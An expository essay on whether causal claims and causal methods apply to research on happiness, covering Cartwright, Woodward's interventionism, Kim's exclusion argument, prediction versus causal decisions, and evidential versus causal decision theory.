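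The argument depends most on its third step, which Cartwright supports by showing how associations can mislead. Suppose smoking causes heart disease but smokers exercise more than other people. Among people who exercise, 10% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get heart disease. Among those who don't, the figures are 40% and 30%. If 80% of smokers exercise and only 20% of non-smokers do, then 16% of all smokers get heart disease, compared with 25% of all non-smokers. Smoking looks protective in the population as a whole, even though it raises the risk in both groups.

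Cartwright proposed that C causes E if and only if

P(E | C, K) > P(E | K) for every K,

where each K is a complete arrangement of the other causes of E, leaving out those that C itself brings about. The rule gives the right answer about smoking, but we can apply it only if we already know what the other causes are. Cartwright accepted this, and said that the rule was not a definition of causation. It is also strict. If exercise cheered up nearly everybody and made compulsive trainers miserable, "exercise makes people happier" would be false under her rule, and we would have to say something narrower about people who don't train compulsively. The average effect that most researchers estimate is more forgiving.

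Ismael illustrates the point about equations with a system whose laws guarantee that A is always k times B, and that anyone who knows both can calculate C. A might cause C, B might cause C, or all three might be effects of something earlier. To tell these apart, we would need to know what would happen to C if A changed while B stayed the same, but the laws guarantee that this never happens when the system runs normally. A driver who only wants to predict an engine's breakdown can ignore the question of cause, since dirty oil is a warning sign either way, but a mechanic deciding whether to change the oil needs to know whether dirty oil causes breakdowns.

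Philosophers still disagree about what Cartwright proved. Hoefer (2003) argues in *Humean Effective Strategies* that a mechanism or a nomological machine is enough to explain why some strategies work, without causal laws being fundamental. Others, called neo-Russellians in PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism*, think causation is real but appears only above the level of fundamental physics. Russell himself softened his view. By 1927 he was writing that physics had always aimed to discover the "causal skeleton of the world", as Ismael notes in *Causation in a Physical World*.

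None of these positions makes causation more doubtful for people than for planets. They also make it hard to give practical advice without relying on causes. Huemer's warning that ignorant governments do harm is a claim about which strategies fail, so it relies on causes as much as the policies he criticises do.

### Interventions

The American philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation around this link with strategies in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, or change how probable its values are. Everything then depends on what counts as an intervention. For a coin toss that decides whether Maria exercises, Woodward's conditions come to this:

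1. The toss changes whether she exercises.
2. It takes over from whatever normally decides the matter, such as her health or her mood that morning.
3. It affects her happiness only through exercise. A toss that also wins her a friendly personal trainer would fail, because the trainer's company might cheer her up.
4. It is unrelated to the other causes of her happiness. A researcher who quietly gave the exercise places to the healthiest volunteers would violate this condition.

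Real experiments usually fall short of the second condition, because people skip sessions, and often of the third. But a causal claim can be true even if nobody carries out the intervention. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward, in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, say it makes sense to ask how changing a quark's mass would change a proton's, although no human being could make that change. Likewise, we can ask how divorce affects happiness without randomising who divorces. A natural event or an administrative procedure may also vary the supposed cause, as when a lottery allocates places at a popular school. Such an event can serve as an instrument, which is a source of variation in the supposed cause that is independent of the confounders.

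Papineau objects that the theory is circular, because its definition of an intervention mentions causes. The theory is no use to someone who has no idea what a cause is, but the circularity is harmless in practice. A researcher can establish that a coin toss affects who exercises, and that it can't affect happiness in any other way, without first assuming that exercise affects happiness.

On Woodward's theory, exercise is a cause of Maria's happiness if making her exercise would make her happier, whether or not any strict law covers the case. Davidson, by contrast, thought that a strict law must cover every case of causation, even if nobody could state that law in mental terms. A lawful connection isn't enough for causation either. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so there may be a lawful connection between needle and storm, but pushing the needle down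 won't bring rain.

Weinberger and colleagues call claims of this kind "thin". The claim "aspirin relieves headaches" leaves out what aspirin contains and how it acts on the body, so later discoveries about its chemistry could explain the relief but would be unlikely to show that there had been none. When a causal claim in psychology turns out to be wrong, researchers can usually find the problem without a new theory of the brain. Weinberger and colleagues give the example of experiments in which slight cues supposedly changed people's behaviour. Other researchers discredited many of these by failing to repeat the results and by finding faults in the statistics.

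Woodward replaces laws with invariance, the degree to which a relation holds when circumstances change or someone intervenes. A spring pulls back twice as hard when we stretch it twice as far, until we stretch it so far that it deforms. Within that range, we can use the relation to predict what pulling the spring will do. The barometer's relation to the storm fails as soon as anyone touches the needle, so it isn't causal. There are many degrees of invariance between that and the most general laws of physics. Exercise might improve the mood of most adults who do a few hours a week, have little effect on people who already do ten, and harm people with certain illnesses. That would still be a causal relation, with a narrower range than the spring's.

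Woodward's account makes the difference between physics and psychology one of degree, which helps the defenders of causal methods. But it also sets a low standard for what counts as a cause. A relation that held only in one office during one winter would qualify, though it would be of little use to a manager elsewhere. The account is therefore compatible with the sceptics' best claim, that causes of happiness are local.

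### The exclusion argument

There is an older worry that no amount of experimental care would remove. If the brain already explains what the body does, a wish or a feeling may have nothing left to do. The Korean-American philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave this worry its best-known form, which applies to Maria's morning run like this:

1. Maria's wish to run depends on her brain. She could not have lacked the wish with her brain and body exactly as they were.
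2. The wish is not the same thing as that state of her brain, because a slightly different brain state could have amounted to the same wish.
3. If a physical event has a cause, it has a physical cause that is enough to bring it about. So some state of Maria's brain is enough to make her legs move.
4. An event doesn't have two separate causes that are each enough for it, except in unusual cases such as two gunmen hitting the same victim at once.
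5. Maria's run is not like that. So her brain state moves her legs and her wish does nothing.

Davidson's view that each mental event is also a physical event doesn't fully answer Kim's argument. Kim could reply that the event moves her legs because of its physical features, and that its being a wish is irrelevant. Kim still thought that wishes affect what people do, so he preferred to reject the second step wherever possible and say that having a wish is just being in a state that plays a certain role. He thought this worked for beliefs and desires but not for the felt quality of experience, which is awkward for anyone who thinks happiness is a feeling.

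Interventionists dispute the fourth step. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, pecking at a scarlet card. The card's being scarlet is enough to make the pigeon peck, but the bird would also have pecked at a crimson card and not at a green one, so the pecking depends on the card's being red. Similarly, Maria would have run if a few of her neurons had fired differently while she still wanted to run, but she would have stayed in bed if she had stopped wanting to. If a cause is something whose change would change the effect, her wish is a cause of her run, and the brain state that realises it does not rule that out.

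How much small differences in the brain matter is a factual question. Weinberger and colleagues use the term "realisation independence" for cases where a large-scale pattern stays the same across many small-scale variations. For example, the pressure of a gas can stay the same while its individual molecules move in many different ways. They think many psychological phenomena likewise hardly depend on the behaviour of any single neuron.

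The philosopher Michael Baumgartner raised a difficulty for this reply. Nobody can change Maria's wish without changing her brain, and her brain state affects her legs. Any intervention on the wish therefore seems to have a second route to the outcome, which Woodward's third condition forbids. Woodward answered by amending the condition to rule out separate routes, such as the friendly trainer, but not the physical state that the wish consists in on that occasion. Every science needs this change, even though it looks like changing the rules to get the right result. We can't heat a gas without speeding up its molecules, and few people conclude from this that temperature has no effects.

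The reply works for happiness only if realisation independence holds for it. Two people might both rate their lives 7 out of 10, one because she is absorbed in her work and the other because he has stopped expecting much. If these two kinds of 7 had different effects on health, "raising happiness to 7" would be an ambiguous intervention. Experiments could reveal this, but a general argument about minds and brains can't rule it out.

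### What makes causal discovery work

Papineau finds it odd that philosophers say so little about why causal methods succeed. There is no obvious reason why patterns of correlation should reveal what causes what. When asked, Pearl tends to call this success a gift from the gods. Weinberger and colleagues look for an explanation in ordinary features of the world. Their approach gives researchers specific things to check, instead of a general argument about whether the methods suit people.

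First, causal methods only work if some variables are unrelated to each other. If everything correlated strongly with everything else, a coin toss would be linked to people's health and wealth, and no experiment could separate them. The world is not like this, partly for physical reasons. Gravity and electrical forces weaken with distance, and most large objects carry no net charge, so how a coin lands in one room has almost no effect on anything next door. In society, influence also travels by telephone and gossip, but the result of a fair lottery still doesn't depend on who was already cheerful.

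Interventions also have to be possible, and the rest of the system has to carry on roughly as before. Weinberger and colleagues call this second condition modularity and say it comes in degrees. Biologists learn what a gene does by disabling it, but they would learn little about its normal role if this made the whole network reorganise itself. People are probably less modular than cells in some respects. Someone who takes up running may also go to bed earlier, drink less and make new friends. A trial can still measure the total effect, but it will be hard to say how much of it came from the running itself.

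The way a cause acts also should not depend on how common the cause is. Temperature falls with altitude at about the same rate in a mountainous country as in a flat one. If we predicted altitude from temperature instead, the best rule would differ between the two countries. Statisticians use asymmetries like this to guess which of two variables is the cause. They tested such methods on pairs whose direction they already knew, including altitude and temperature, and the methods did much better than chance. The benefit of exercise might depend partly on how common exercise is. If some of the benefit comes from other people's admiration, it could shrink once everybody is fit.

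These features need to hold only approximately, and only over the period being studied. Farming may slowly alter the climate, but a researcher studying one region's harvests over five years can safely treat rainfall as unaffected by the crops. This weakens the objection that countless things influence people, because a researcher doesn't have to list them all, only find a source of variation that is independent enough of the important ones.

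Weinberger and colleagues' main example of a subject where causal analysis may not work comes from physics. In general relativity, matter and the geometry of space and time affect each other. But a physicist can't fully specify the matter without already using some of the geometry, so it is unclear what changing the matter alone would mean. If that is right, the division between physical things and people doesn't determine where causal inference works.

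Their argument has a gap for happiness. They infer that the world has these features partly from the success of causal methods, but most of those successes are in physics, biology and medicine. Critics dispute whether the methods have been comparably successful in research on happiness. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether the features hold for happiness, and some of them, such as realisation independence, are much more doubtful than others.

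### Causes as tools

Shan and colleagues defend an epistemic theory of causality, on which causal claims are tools that help us predict, explain and control, and do not describe a relation that exists independently of our ways of finding out. They compare it with the view that a probability is a reasonable degree of belief and not a property of the dice. On their theory, A is a cause of B if that claim would count as established under every ideal method of judging causes, given all the facts there will ever be. An ideal method would, among other things, lead to successful predictions and actions, settle many questions, reach conclusions that seldom have to be withdrawn, and be simple enough to use.

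On this theory, our causal beliefs should include both pushing and persuading if believing in them serves the same purposes, even though the two have little in common. This makes the theory attractive for subjects such as happiness, which researchers study using questionnaires, brain scans and interviews that nobody knows how to reduce to one another.

Shan and colleagues think that researchers normally need evidence that A and B are correlated after accounting for confounders, and that some mechanism connects them. Their main example is social status and health. Lower status was associated with higher mortality from all fourteen major causes of death in one classification, but sceptics suspected that status was only a proxy for unknown causes of disease. The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan and their colleagues then identified many mechanisms linking status to health, including money,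 knowledge, stressful jobs and crowded housing. No single mechanism accounts for most of the association, and their relative importance changes over time. A trial can be useful before anyone understands the mechanism. If it is well run, it is itself evidence that some mechanism exists, because it makes confounding a less likely explanation.

One argument for the theory seems weaker than Shan and colleagues suggest. They say it is hard to see how anyone could produce a counterexample, since an ideal method would give the right answer in any case we could think of. But that follows simply from calling the method ideal. To find out whether exercise makes people happier, we would still have to decide which of our actual methods to trust. The theory also leaves unclear why some causal beliefs are better tools than others. Weinberger and colleagues at least offer an explanation in terms of what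 the world is like.

### Drawing causal conclusions without saying so

While philosophers argued over whether causes exist in the human sciences, many psychologists stopped using the word "cause". *The Taboo Against Explicit Causal Inference in Nonexperimental Psychology* (Grosz, Rohrer and Thoemmes, 2020) argues that this habit does harm. A psychologist who hasn't run an experiment will write that exercise "predicts" happiness or "is linked to" it, and may end the article by recommending exercise. That recommendation makes sense only if exercise makes people happier. The psychologist has therefore drawn a causal conclusion without stating the assumptions behind it, which makes those assumptions hard for readers to challenge.

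Bailey and colleagues describe how denying a causal aim can protect weak research. Suppose an analyst uses test scores and social skills to predict people's earnings, then discusses how "important" each skill is. If a critic points out a missing confounder, the analyst can answer that the data aren't experimental, so the study was never causal. Bailey and colleagues suggest separating what a study is trying to estimate from how certain its answer is. Researchers can aim to estimate a causal effect and admit that their study provides only a rough guess.

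Stating the question explicitly can also clear up disagreements that look like failures of method. In one project, many teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Their estimates varied widely. Two sociologists later noticed that some teams had asked whether such players received more red cards, while others had tried to isolate the effect of skin tone itself from other differences between players. The estimates from teams that asked the second question were much closer together.

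### Putting imperfect studies together

Even a clear question can be hard to answer. Bailey and colleagues explain how much can go wrong, using the effect of happiness on health as their running example. Existing illness may affect both. Measuring happiness before health doesn't guarantee that happiness came first, because people's moods often change in anticipation of an event. Sleep may be both a confounder and one of the ways happiness improves health, in which case the estimate will be wrong whether or not researchers adjust for it.

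The way a sample is selected can create a false pattern even if researchers adjust for nothing. Some studies of police violence have used records of people whom officers stopped. If officers stop members of one group on flimsier grounds, a larger share of the people stopped from that group will have done nothing wrong. Officers who treated everybody alike after the stop would then use force on that group less often. Equal rates of force could therefore conceal discrimination. Studies of happiness have the same problem if happy people and healthy people are both more likely to volunteer.

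The right time to measure an effect is often unclear too. An alcoholic drink may raise someone's confidence for an evening but have no effect a week later, while the effects of parenting may take years to appear. An experiment on happiness is also likely to be fat-handed, meaning it changes other things at the same time. A self-help workshop might make people happier and also persuade them to look after themselves, so an improvement in their health wouldn't show that happiness was responsible. Solving one of these problems often makes another worse. Randomising removes confounding, for instance, but the treatments researchers can randomise tend to be fat-handed.

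Bailey and colleagues conclude that no single study should settle such a question. They recommend triangulation, which means comparing studies whose likely errors differ. For example, researchers can compare trials of several treatments with long-running surveys, and any disagreement is a clue to what went wrong in one or the other. One group of researchers used this idea to examine whether smacking children makes them more antisocial, applying the same analysis to grounding and psychotherapy. If therapy appeared to do as much damage as smacking, a likely explanation would be that badly behaved children get more of all three, and that the analysis had failed to allow for this.

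The most encouraging example concerns schooling. The economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin studied an experiment in which some families received money if their children went to school. Using only data from families that got no money, they built a model of how families decide about schooling and calculated how the payments should affect attendance. The payments raised attendance by the amount they had predicted, which is evidence against the view that human choices are too complicated for causal models. However, they made this prediction about a group, and attendance is easy to count. Predicting how much happier the children would be is harder, and agreement between studies is less reassuring if they all share a fault, such as a flawed questionnaire.

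### A diagram of well-being

Even good estimates are hard to use if nobody knows how the causes fit together. Tamberg, Fisch-Romito and Steinberger (2026), in *Determinants of Well-Being*, compared seven influential reviews of what affects well-being and found that they mostly presented lists. Income is on all seven, genes are on two, and green space is on one. These lists put every item on the same level, but income may improve people's lives largely by paying for other items, and gender may matter partly because it affects how much time people spend with their families.

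Tamberg and colleagues drew a diagram instead. In it, the natural environment and the economic and political system shape a person's position in society and what is available to them, from food to the company of friends. These affect whether the person's needs are satisfied, then their moods, and finally how they rate their life. Personality, skills and beliefs influence most stages. The arrows often run both ways. For example, relaxing after exercise can make someone want to exercise again.

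The order of the boxes adds three things to a list.

- It shows how one cause works through another. If kindergarten helps children make friends only because they meet other children there, it will do nothing for a child whose number of playmates stays the same.
- It helps researchers choose what to adjust for. Suppose unemployment insurance raises life satisfaction by a full point among people who lose their jobs, 0.7 of it by protecting their standard of living and the rest by sparing them a humiliating application for welfare. A study that held the standard of living constant would report an effect of only 0.3. The study should adjust for income before the job loss, though, because that is a likely confounder.
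- It suggests where to intervene. A government could make healthy food easier to get, teach children to notice what they are grateful for, or reduce inequality so that a person's rank matters less. All three might raise life satisfaction, but teaching gratitude would do nothing directly for someone who was hungry.

The diagram has no numbers on it, so a government can't use it to work out which of these would do the most good. Tamberg and colleagues say that gratitude might improve people's lives by lifting their mood, or hold them back by making them put up with bad conditions, and that the diagram can't show which effect would be stronger in the long run. They call it a template rather than a strict causal graph, because the boxes stand for families of variables and the arrows form loops.

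A further limitation is that every other box in the diagram has an arrow to life satisfaction. That may well be accurate, since people can take anything into account when they rate their lives, but it means the diagram rules out nothing as a direct influence. Pearl points out that the strongest assumptions in a causal graph are the arrows it leaves out, so a researcher who wanted to estimate the effect of exercise would have to name particular variables, put them in time order and defend each missing arrow.

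## The case for acting on correlations

Most people who have to make a decision have neither a trial nor a causal graph they could defend. Some of them say that a correlation is often enough to act on, which could mean any of three things:

- Some decisions depend only on what is going to happen, so a forecast is enough.
- A correlation makes an effect more likely, and if acting is cheap, a modest chance of an effect is enough.
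- Rational choice isn't about causes at all. People should do whatever would be the best news about how things will turn out.

Someone can accept any of these claims without the others. The claims about forecasts and low-stakes actions are largely right, though they rely on causal beliefs more than they seem to. The claim about good news is more radical, but it makes less difference to decisions about happiness than one might expect.

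### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) argues that economists have concentrated on causal questions and neglected decisions that require only prediction. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely it is to rain, while someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain.

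They express the difference in a formula. Let X be what someone does, Y an outcome such as rain, and π how well things turn out for that person. Then

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X).

The first term is the benefit of the action for a given amount of rain. An umbrella is useful in a downpour but not in sunshine, so working out this term takes a forecast. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X, the effect of the action on the rain, which takes causal inference to estimate. This term is zero for umbrellas, because they don't affect the weather. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so its first term is zero.

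The main example in *Prediction Policy Problems* is hip and knee replacement among older Americans. The operation costs roughly $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it is worthwhile only for patients who will live long enough to benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues took the insurance records of 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010, and used two-thirds of them to build a model that predicts who will die between one and twelve months afterwards. They left out deaths in the first month, which the operation might have caused. About 4% of all the patients died in the period studied, but among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, more than 40% did. Kleinberg and colleagues calculate that giving the riskiest tenth's operations to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also delay the operation for 38,533 people who would have survived.

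This decision does depend on a causal claim, that new joints relieve pain, but doctors already knew that. Carrying an umbrella likewise depends on believing that umbrellas keep people dry. A decision "needs only prediction" when the causal part is already settled and only the forecast is missing. For example, a health service with a therapy that works could use a forecast of who will become depressed this winter to decide whom to offer it to. Maria's decision is more like whether to do a rain dance, because she is considering running mainly to become happier and doesn't know whether it would have that effect.

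Data can be good enough to predict an outcome without showing what causes it. *Causal Inference from Big Data?*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch, discusses a model that predicts from details of a breast tumour whether the patient will respond to chemotherapy. Patients with a poor forecast could avoid the side effects of a treatment that is unlikely to help them, or join a trial of something new. But if the tumours that respond poorly share three overactive signalling pathways, a drug company couldn't tell from the data which one to block, because any of them might be driving the growth or might be a by-product of whatever is.

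### Good choices from bad estimates

Even when a decision depends on an effect, the decision-maker may not need to know its size. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, give the example of a firm that wants to send an offer to every customer if the offer would raise their chance of buying by at least 1%. If the true figure for some customer is 3%, an estimate of 10% leads to the right decision, while an estimate of 0.9% leads to the wrong one despite being much closer to the truth.

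A biased study can therefore be a better guide than an unbiased one. Suppose running is worth the trouble for Maria if it raises her life satisfaction by more than 0.2 points, and the true effect is 0.5. A small trial is right on average, but its standard error (the typical size of its chance errors) is 0.4, so it has a 23% chance of giving an estimate below 0.2 and putting her off. A huge survey has a standard error of only 0.05. Confounding lowers its average estimate to 0.35, but the survey will give an estimate below 0.2 less than one time in 700.

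Maria doesn't know the true effect. If it were zero and confounding added 0.4 points, the survey results would favour running almost every time. To trust the survey, she needs some idea of the bias's direction and possible size. That is a causal judgement, though much rougher than an estimate of the effect.

Fernández-Loría and Provost also show that a model can help people choose well without estimating effects. The advertising company Criteo had shown an advertisement to a random 85% of nearly 14 million internet users. Fernández-Loría and Provost trained one model to predict how much the advertisement would raise each person's chance of buying. They trained a second model to predict who would buy without seeing the advertisement, using only the users who hadn't seen it, so this model had less than a sixth as much data. When they tested both on users they had set aside, the second model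 was better at finding the people the advertisement worked on. The people most likely to buy anyway were also the easiest to persuade, and it is much easier to predict who will buy than who will be persuaded.

Fernández-Loría and Provost say this works only when outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to predict than effects, and the aim is to rank people. Similar models have done poorly in efforts to stop customers from leaving, where an offer can backfire. A charity that sends visitors to the loneliest people on its list takes the same risk, since those people may gain the most from company or may be too ill or too suspicious to enjoy it. Fernández-Loría and Provost could tell which of their models was better only because Criteo had randomised who saw the advertisement. They recommend trials to check such policies, even when the policies can be designed without them.

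### What a cheap bet is worth

Suppose a new habit has a 30% chance of making someone better off by 10 units, a 20% chance of making them worse off by 10, and a 50% chance of doing nothing. Taking it up costs 1 unit whatever happens. Its expected value is

0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 0,

so there is nothing to choose between acting and not acting. If the habit couldn't do any harm, the value would rise to 3 − 1 = 2, and it would be worth taking up even though it would probably achieve nothing. If it were harmless but cost 4, the value would be −1.

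The calculation can also include a trial. Someone who could find out in advance whether the habit would help would take it up only if it did. In the original case, the habit helps 30% of the time and then brings a net gain of 10 − 1 = 9 units, so this plan is worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 units. The most anyone should give up for the information is 2.7 units minus the value of the best choice without it.

| | Acting at once | Finding out first | Most the information is worth |
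|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| No risk of harm | 2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| No risk of harm, cost of 4 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In the last row the best choice without information is to do nothing, which is worth 0.

Real trials sometimes give wrong results, which lowers these figures. Suppose a trial's result favours the habit 80% of the time when it helps and 10% of the time when it doesn't. In the original case, acting on the result is worth 1.89. If there is no risk of harm, acting on it is worth 2.09, only 0.09 more than taking up the habit at once. So a person considering something cheap and safe has little reason to wait for better evidence. A government considering the same thing for a million people has more reason to wait, because the benefit of a trial grows with the number of people who will use its result, while the trial's cost stays roughly the same.

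A correlation can be enough to give a habit a 30% chance of helping. Suppose that before seeing any data, someone gives the habit one chance in eight. Then a survey shows that people with the habit are happier, and this pattern is three times as likely to appear if the habit helps as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1:7 to 3:7, which is a 30% chance. If confounding is so common that the pattern would be nearly as likely without any effect, the correlation barely changes the odds. The case for acting on correlations therefore depends on how often they reflect real effects, and only comparisons with trials can settle that.

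The 30% in this sum is the chance that taking up the habit *would make* someone better off, which is a belief about an effect. Someone who reasons like this is still doing causal inference, but with weak evidence. The number is also ambiguous. It could mean there is a 30% chance that the habit helps everybody, or that it helps three people in ten. If the effect is the same for everyone, an ordinary trial would show whether the habit helps. If the effect varies, a trial would mostly show the average, and someone might learn more by trying the habit for a month.

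### Good news and good results

The most radical argument for relying on correlations comes from philosophy. Evidential decision theory, which the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, tells people to choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S),

where S runs over the possible states of the world and U is how good each result would be. Causal decision theory replaces P(S | A), the probability of S *given* that someone does A, with the probability that S *would* hold if they did it. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good".

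Evidential and causal decision theory seem to disagree about a case known as the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) values smoking at 1 and dying of cancer at −1,000. If 20% of smokers and 5% of everyone else die of cancer, smoking has an evidential value of 1 − 200 = −199 and abstaining has a value of −50, so evidential decision theory apparently recommends abstaining. But abstaining can't change anybody's genes. Smoking adds 1 without changing a person's risk of cancer, so causal decision theory recommends smoking.

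A company that insured American college teachers wrote to Cartwright that its customers lived longer than those of ordinary insurers, but that it "simply wouldn't be true" to say that she would live longer if she bought a policy. Presumably college teachers already lived longer than most people. Nobody would buy life insurance to live longer, however strong the correlation, and the smoking lesion problem has the same structure.

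Cartwright's remedy is to judge strategies by her rule for causes, which compares people who are alike in every other cause of the goal and then averages the results. Sorting people by anything else can mislead. The University of California at Berkeley once rejected a larger share of women than of men who applied to its graduate school. The difference mostly disappeared within individual departments, because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. This comparison supported Berkeley's defence because the choice of department affects an applicant's chances. Sorting applicants by how well they roller-skated would not have supported it, even if the difference had disappeared, because skating ability doesn't affect admission.

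### The tickle defence

Evidential decision theorists have a good reply about smoking. The American philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational person in the imaginary world already knows whether she wants to smoke, because she feels the desire, like a tickle, before she decides. The desire is bad news about her genes, but once she has it, lighting a cigarette tells her nothing more about them. If people who feel the desire have the same risk of cancer whether or not they give in, then P(cancer | desire, smoke) = P(cancer | desire, abstain), and under evidential decision theory she should smoke.

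*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, an online defence of the theory, similarly argues that abstaining from smoking is evidence of good health if you do it because you can't stand tobacco, but not if you do it to avoid cancer.

In the invented town where exercise had no effect, 62% of people who exercised were happy, but most of them exercised because they were healthy. Someone who starts running after reading that figure isn't a typical member of that group. She also knows how healthy she is and why she is about to run, so an evidential decision theorist would tell her to compare herself with people like her. The theory therefore doesn't support acting on a raw survey correlation, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

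The defence works only if people know themselves well enough. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) points out that Eells assumed a common cause could affect what people do only through their beliefs and desires. His defence would not cover a gene that made people reach for cigarettes absent-mindedly. David Lewis objected that some people don't know their own beliefs and desires, and Paul Horwich objected that someone can know them without knowing how they produce her choices. Eells answered Horwich with a version in which people keep updating their beliefs as they deliberate. Howard Sobel thought this version still failed in some cases, and that even when evidential decision theory gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reason. His second objection is fair as a point about what makes a choice rational, but someone who only wants to know what to do can ignore it.

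### Price, Ahmed and the two boxes

Philosophers have mostly used Newcomb's problem to debate whether to act on correlations. Someone can take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted she would take both. Evidential decision theory, without a tickle defence, recommends taking only the opaque box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because her choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

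In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box tend to leave richer, and evidentialists ask their opponents why they aren't rich if they are so clever. Causal decision theorists answer that the game rewards irrational people. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, adds that the evidentialists' success doesn't generalise to other problems. Lewis complained that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational", because it advises people to avoid producing bad news about things they can't change. *EDT and the Ostrich* accepts the complaint but argues that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, and offers a different case.

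The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends evidential decision theory partly because it assumes less. He argues that if its advice is as good as causal decision theory's, a theory of choice doesn't need causes. He accepts the tickle defence for cases like smoking, and he has written that no real person will ever face Newcomb's problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, disputes this, describing versions that someone could set up with present technology, in which the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. He argues that taking both boxes is clearly right in these versions. Ahmed also objects that causal decision theory can approve each of a series of choices that together leave a person worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, that nobody can choose a whole series at once, so we should judge each choice by the options available when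 the person makes it.

Huw Price, an Australian philosopher, wants to reconcile causal and evidential decision theory. He thinks the two are related as the objective chance of an event is related to a well-informed person's confidence in it, so the apparent conflict between them goes away. He supports this with cases where someone knows in advance how a chance event will turn out. Adam Bales and J. Dmitri Gallow answer that causal decision theory can handle such cases on its own.

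The dispute remains open, but little about happiness depends on it. No predictor is rewarding people for the way they choose, and most of the factors that make a survey misleading are ones the tickle defence covers or Cartwright would hold fixed. If Maria uses everything she knows about herself, she will usually make the same choice under either theory.

### Doing without the word "cause"

Some people would stop talking about causes for a less technical reason. One essayist on an internet forum argues that "cause" is a muddle of statistics and intuition. Shoe size and ancestry might predict height as well as growth hormone does, but only the hormone sounds like a cause. People readily accept that poverty or a bad education causes violence, but resist the idea that lead in the blood does, because a residue of metal seems too trivial to explain something so important. The essayist considers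 the evidence for lead much stronger.

The essayist is probably right that people judge causes partly by what sounds fitting. But both examples rely on the idea of intervention, which they are meant to discredit. The essayist separates shoe size from growth hormone by imagining someone pumping a man's feet full of salt water. Some of the evidence about lead also comes from interventions, since the essayist says that crime fell after governments banned leaded petrol or replaced lead pipes.

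Readers raised other difficulties in comments on the essay. One said that if a cause is something that would have made a difference, causes still differ from effects in a world where everything is fixed in advance. A second called causality a feature of our models and not of the world. Another replied that a good map fits the territory, and how well it fits is a fact about the world. The essayist later conceded that the word would be useful if people gave it stronger definitions, perhaps different ones for different purposes. Interventions and potential outcomes are attempts to provide such definitions.

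### When several causes fit

The best objection to acting on correlations comes from research on well-being. Even if a correlation is real and reflects some effect, a government may not be able to work out from it what to do. *Wellbeing Public Policy Needs More Theory* (Fabian, Agarwala and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two of the field's best-known findings.

The Easterlin paradox, which the economist Richard Easterlin described in 1974, is that richer people and richer countries report higher life satisfaction, but life satisfaction doesn't seem to rise as incomes grow over time. Other economists dispute the pattern. Another finding is that people are happier in youth and old age than in middle age. This U-shaped curve is strongest in rich countries and absent in the Middle East and the former communist countries. Each finding has several possible explanations, which would suggest different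 policies.

| Finding | Possible explanation | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Growth doesn't raise life satisfaction | People care about having more than others | Tax heavy spenders to stop the competition |
| | A scale that stops at 10 hides real gains | Keep trying to raise incomes |
| Happiness dips in middle age | People work hardest then, to save for later | Spread work and income more evenly over life |
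| | People handle emotions better as they age | Teach emotional skills earlier |
| | Some societies support old people well | Bring old people into community life |

Even the top row of the table is open to doubt. If people will always compete for status, taxing expensive cars may only lead them to show off with something else, and a tax on income or wealth might work better. People in countries with more progressive taxes do report higher life satisfaction, but Fabian and colleagues note that these countries also tend to spend more on social security. If the spending explains the higher satisfaction, a government that raised the tax but spent the money on something else would not get the increase it expected.

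A correlation can also be stronger across cities than across individuals. Education is one of the strongest predictors of how satisfied a city's residents are overall, but a weak predictor of how satisfied any one person is. Someone who read only the study of cities might greatly overestimate how much going to university would improve their own satisfaction.

Fabian and colleagues say they aren't demanding perfect knowledge. *Wellbeing public policy needs more theory* (Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of their argument, gives three situations in which governments can act without much theory. In the first, researchers already understand the mechanism fairly well, as with courses that teach people to feel grateful for what they have. In the second, delay would do great harm. For example, nobody fully understands how treatments for mental illness work, but trials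 show that they do, and the illnesses are terrible. In the third, the alternative is worse, as when existing economic policy rests on evidence that is no better. Only the third really supports acting on a correlation, since the examples of the other two rest on experiments. Fabian and colleagues add that a government in that position should admit how little it knows and not call its policy "evidence-based".

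Another argument for acting on correlations is that people can sometimes act on several explanations at once. Doctors in some places now send lonely or unhappy patients to local groups, a practice called social prescribing. If it helps, the reason might be company, exercise, or time spent among trees. A walking group in a park offers all three. Researchers would call this a fat-handed intervention, and it teaches them little because it changes several possible causes together, but the patient can benefit before anyone knows which of them matters.

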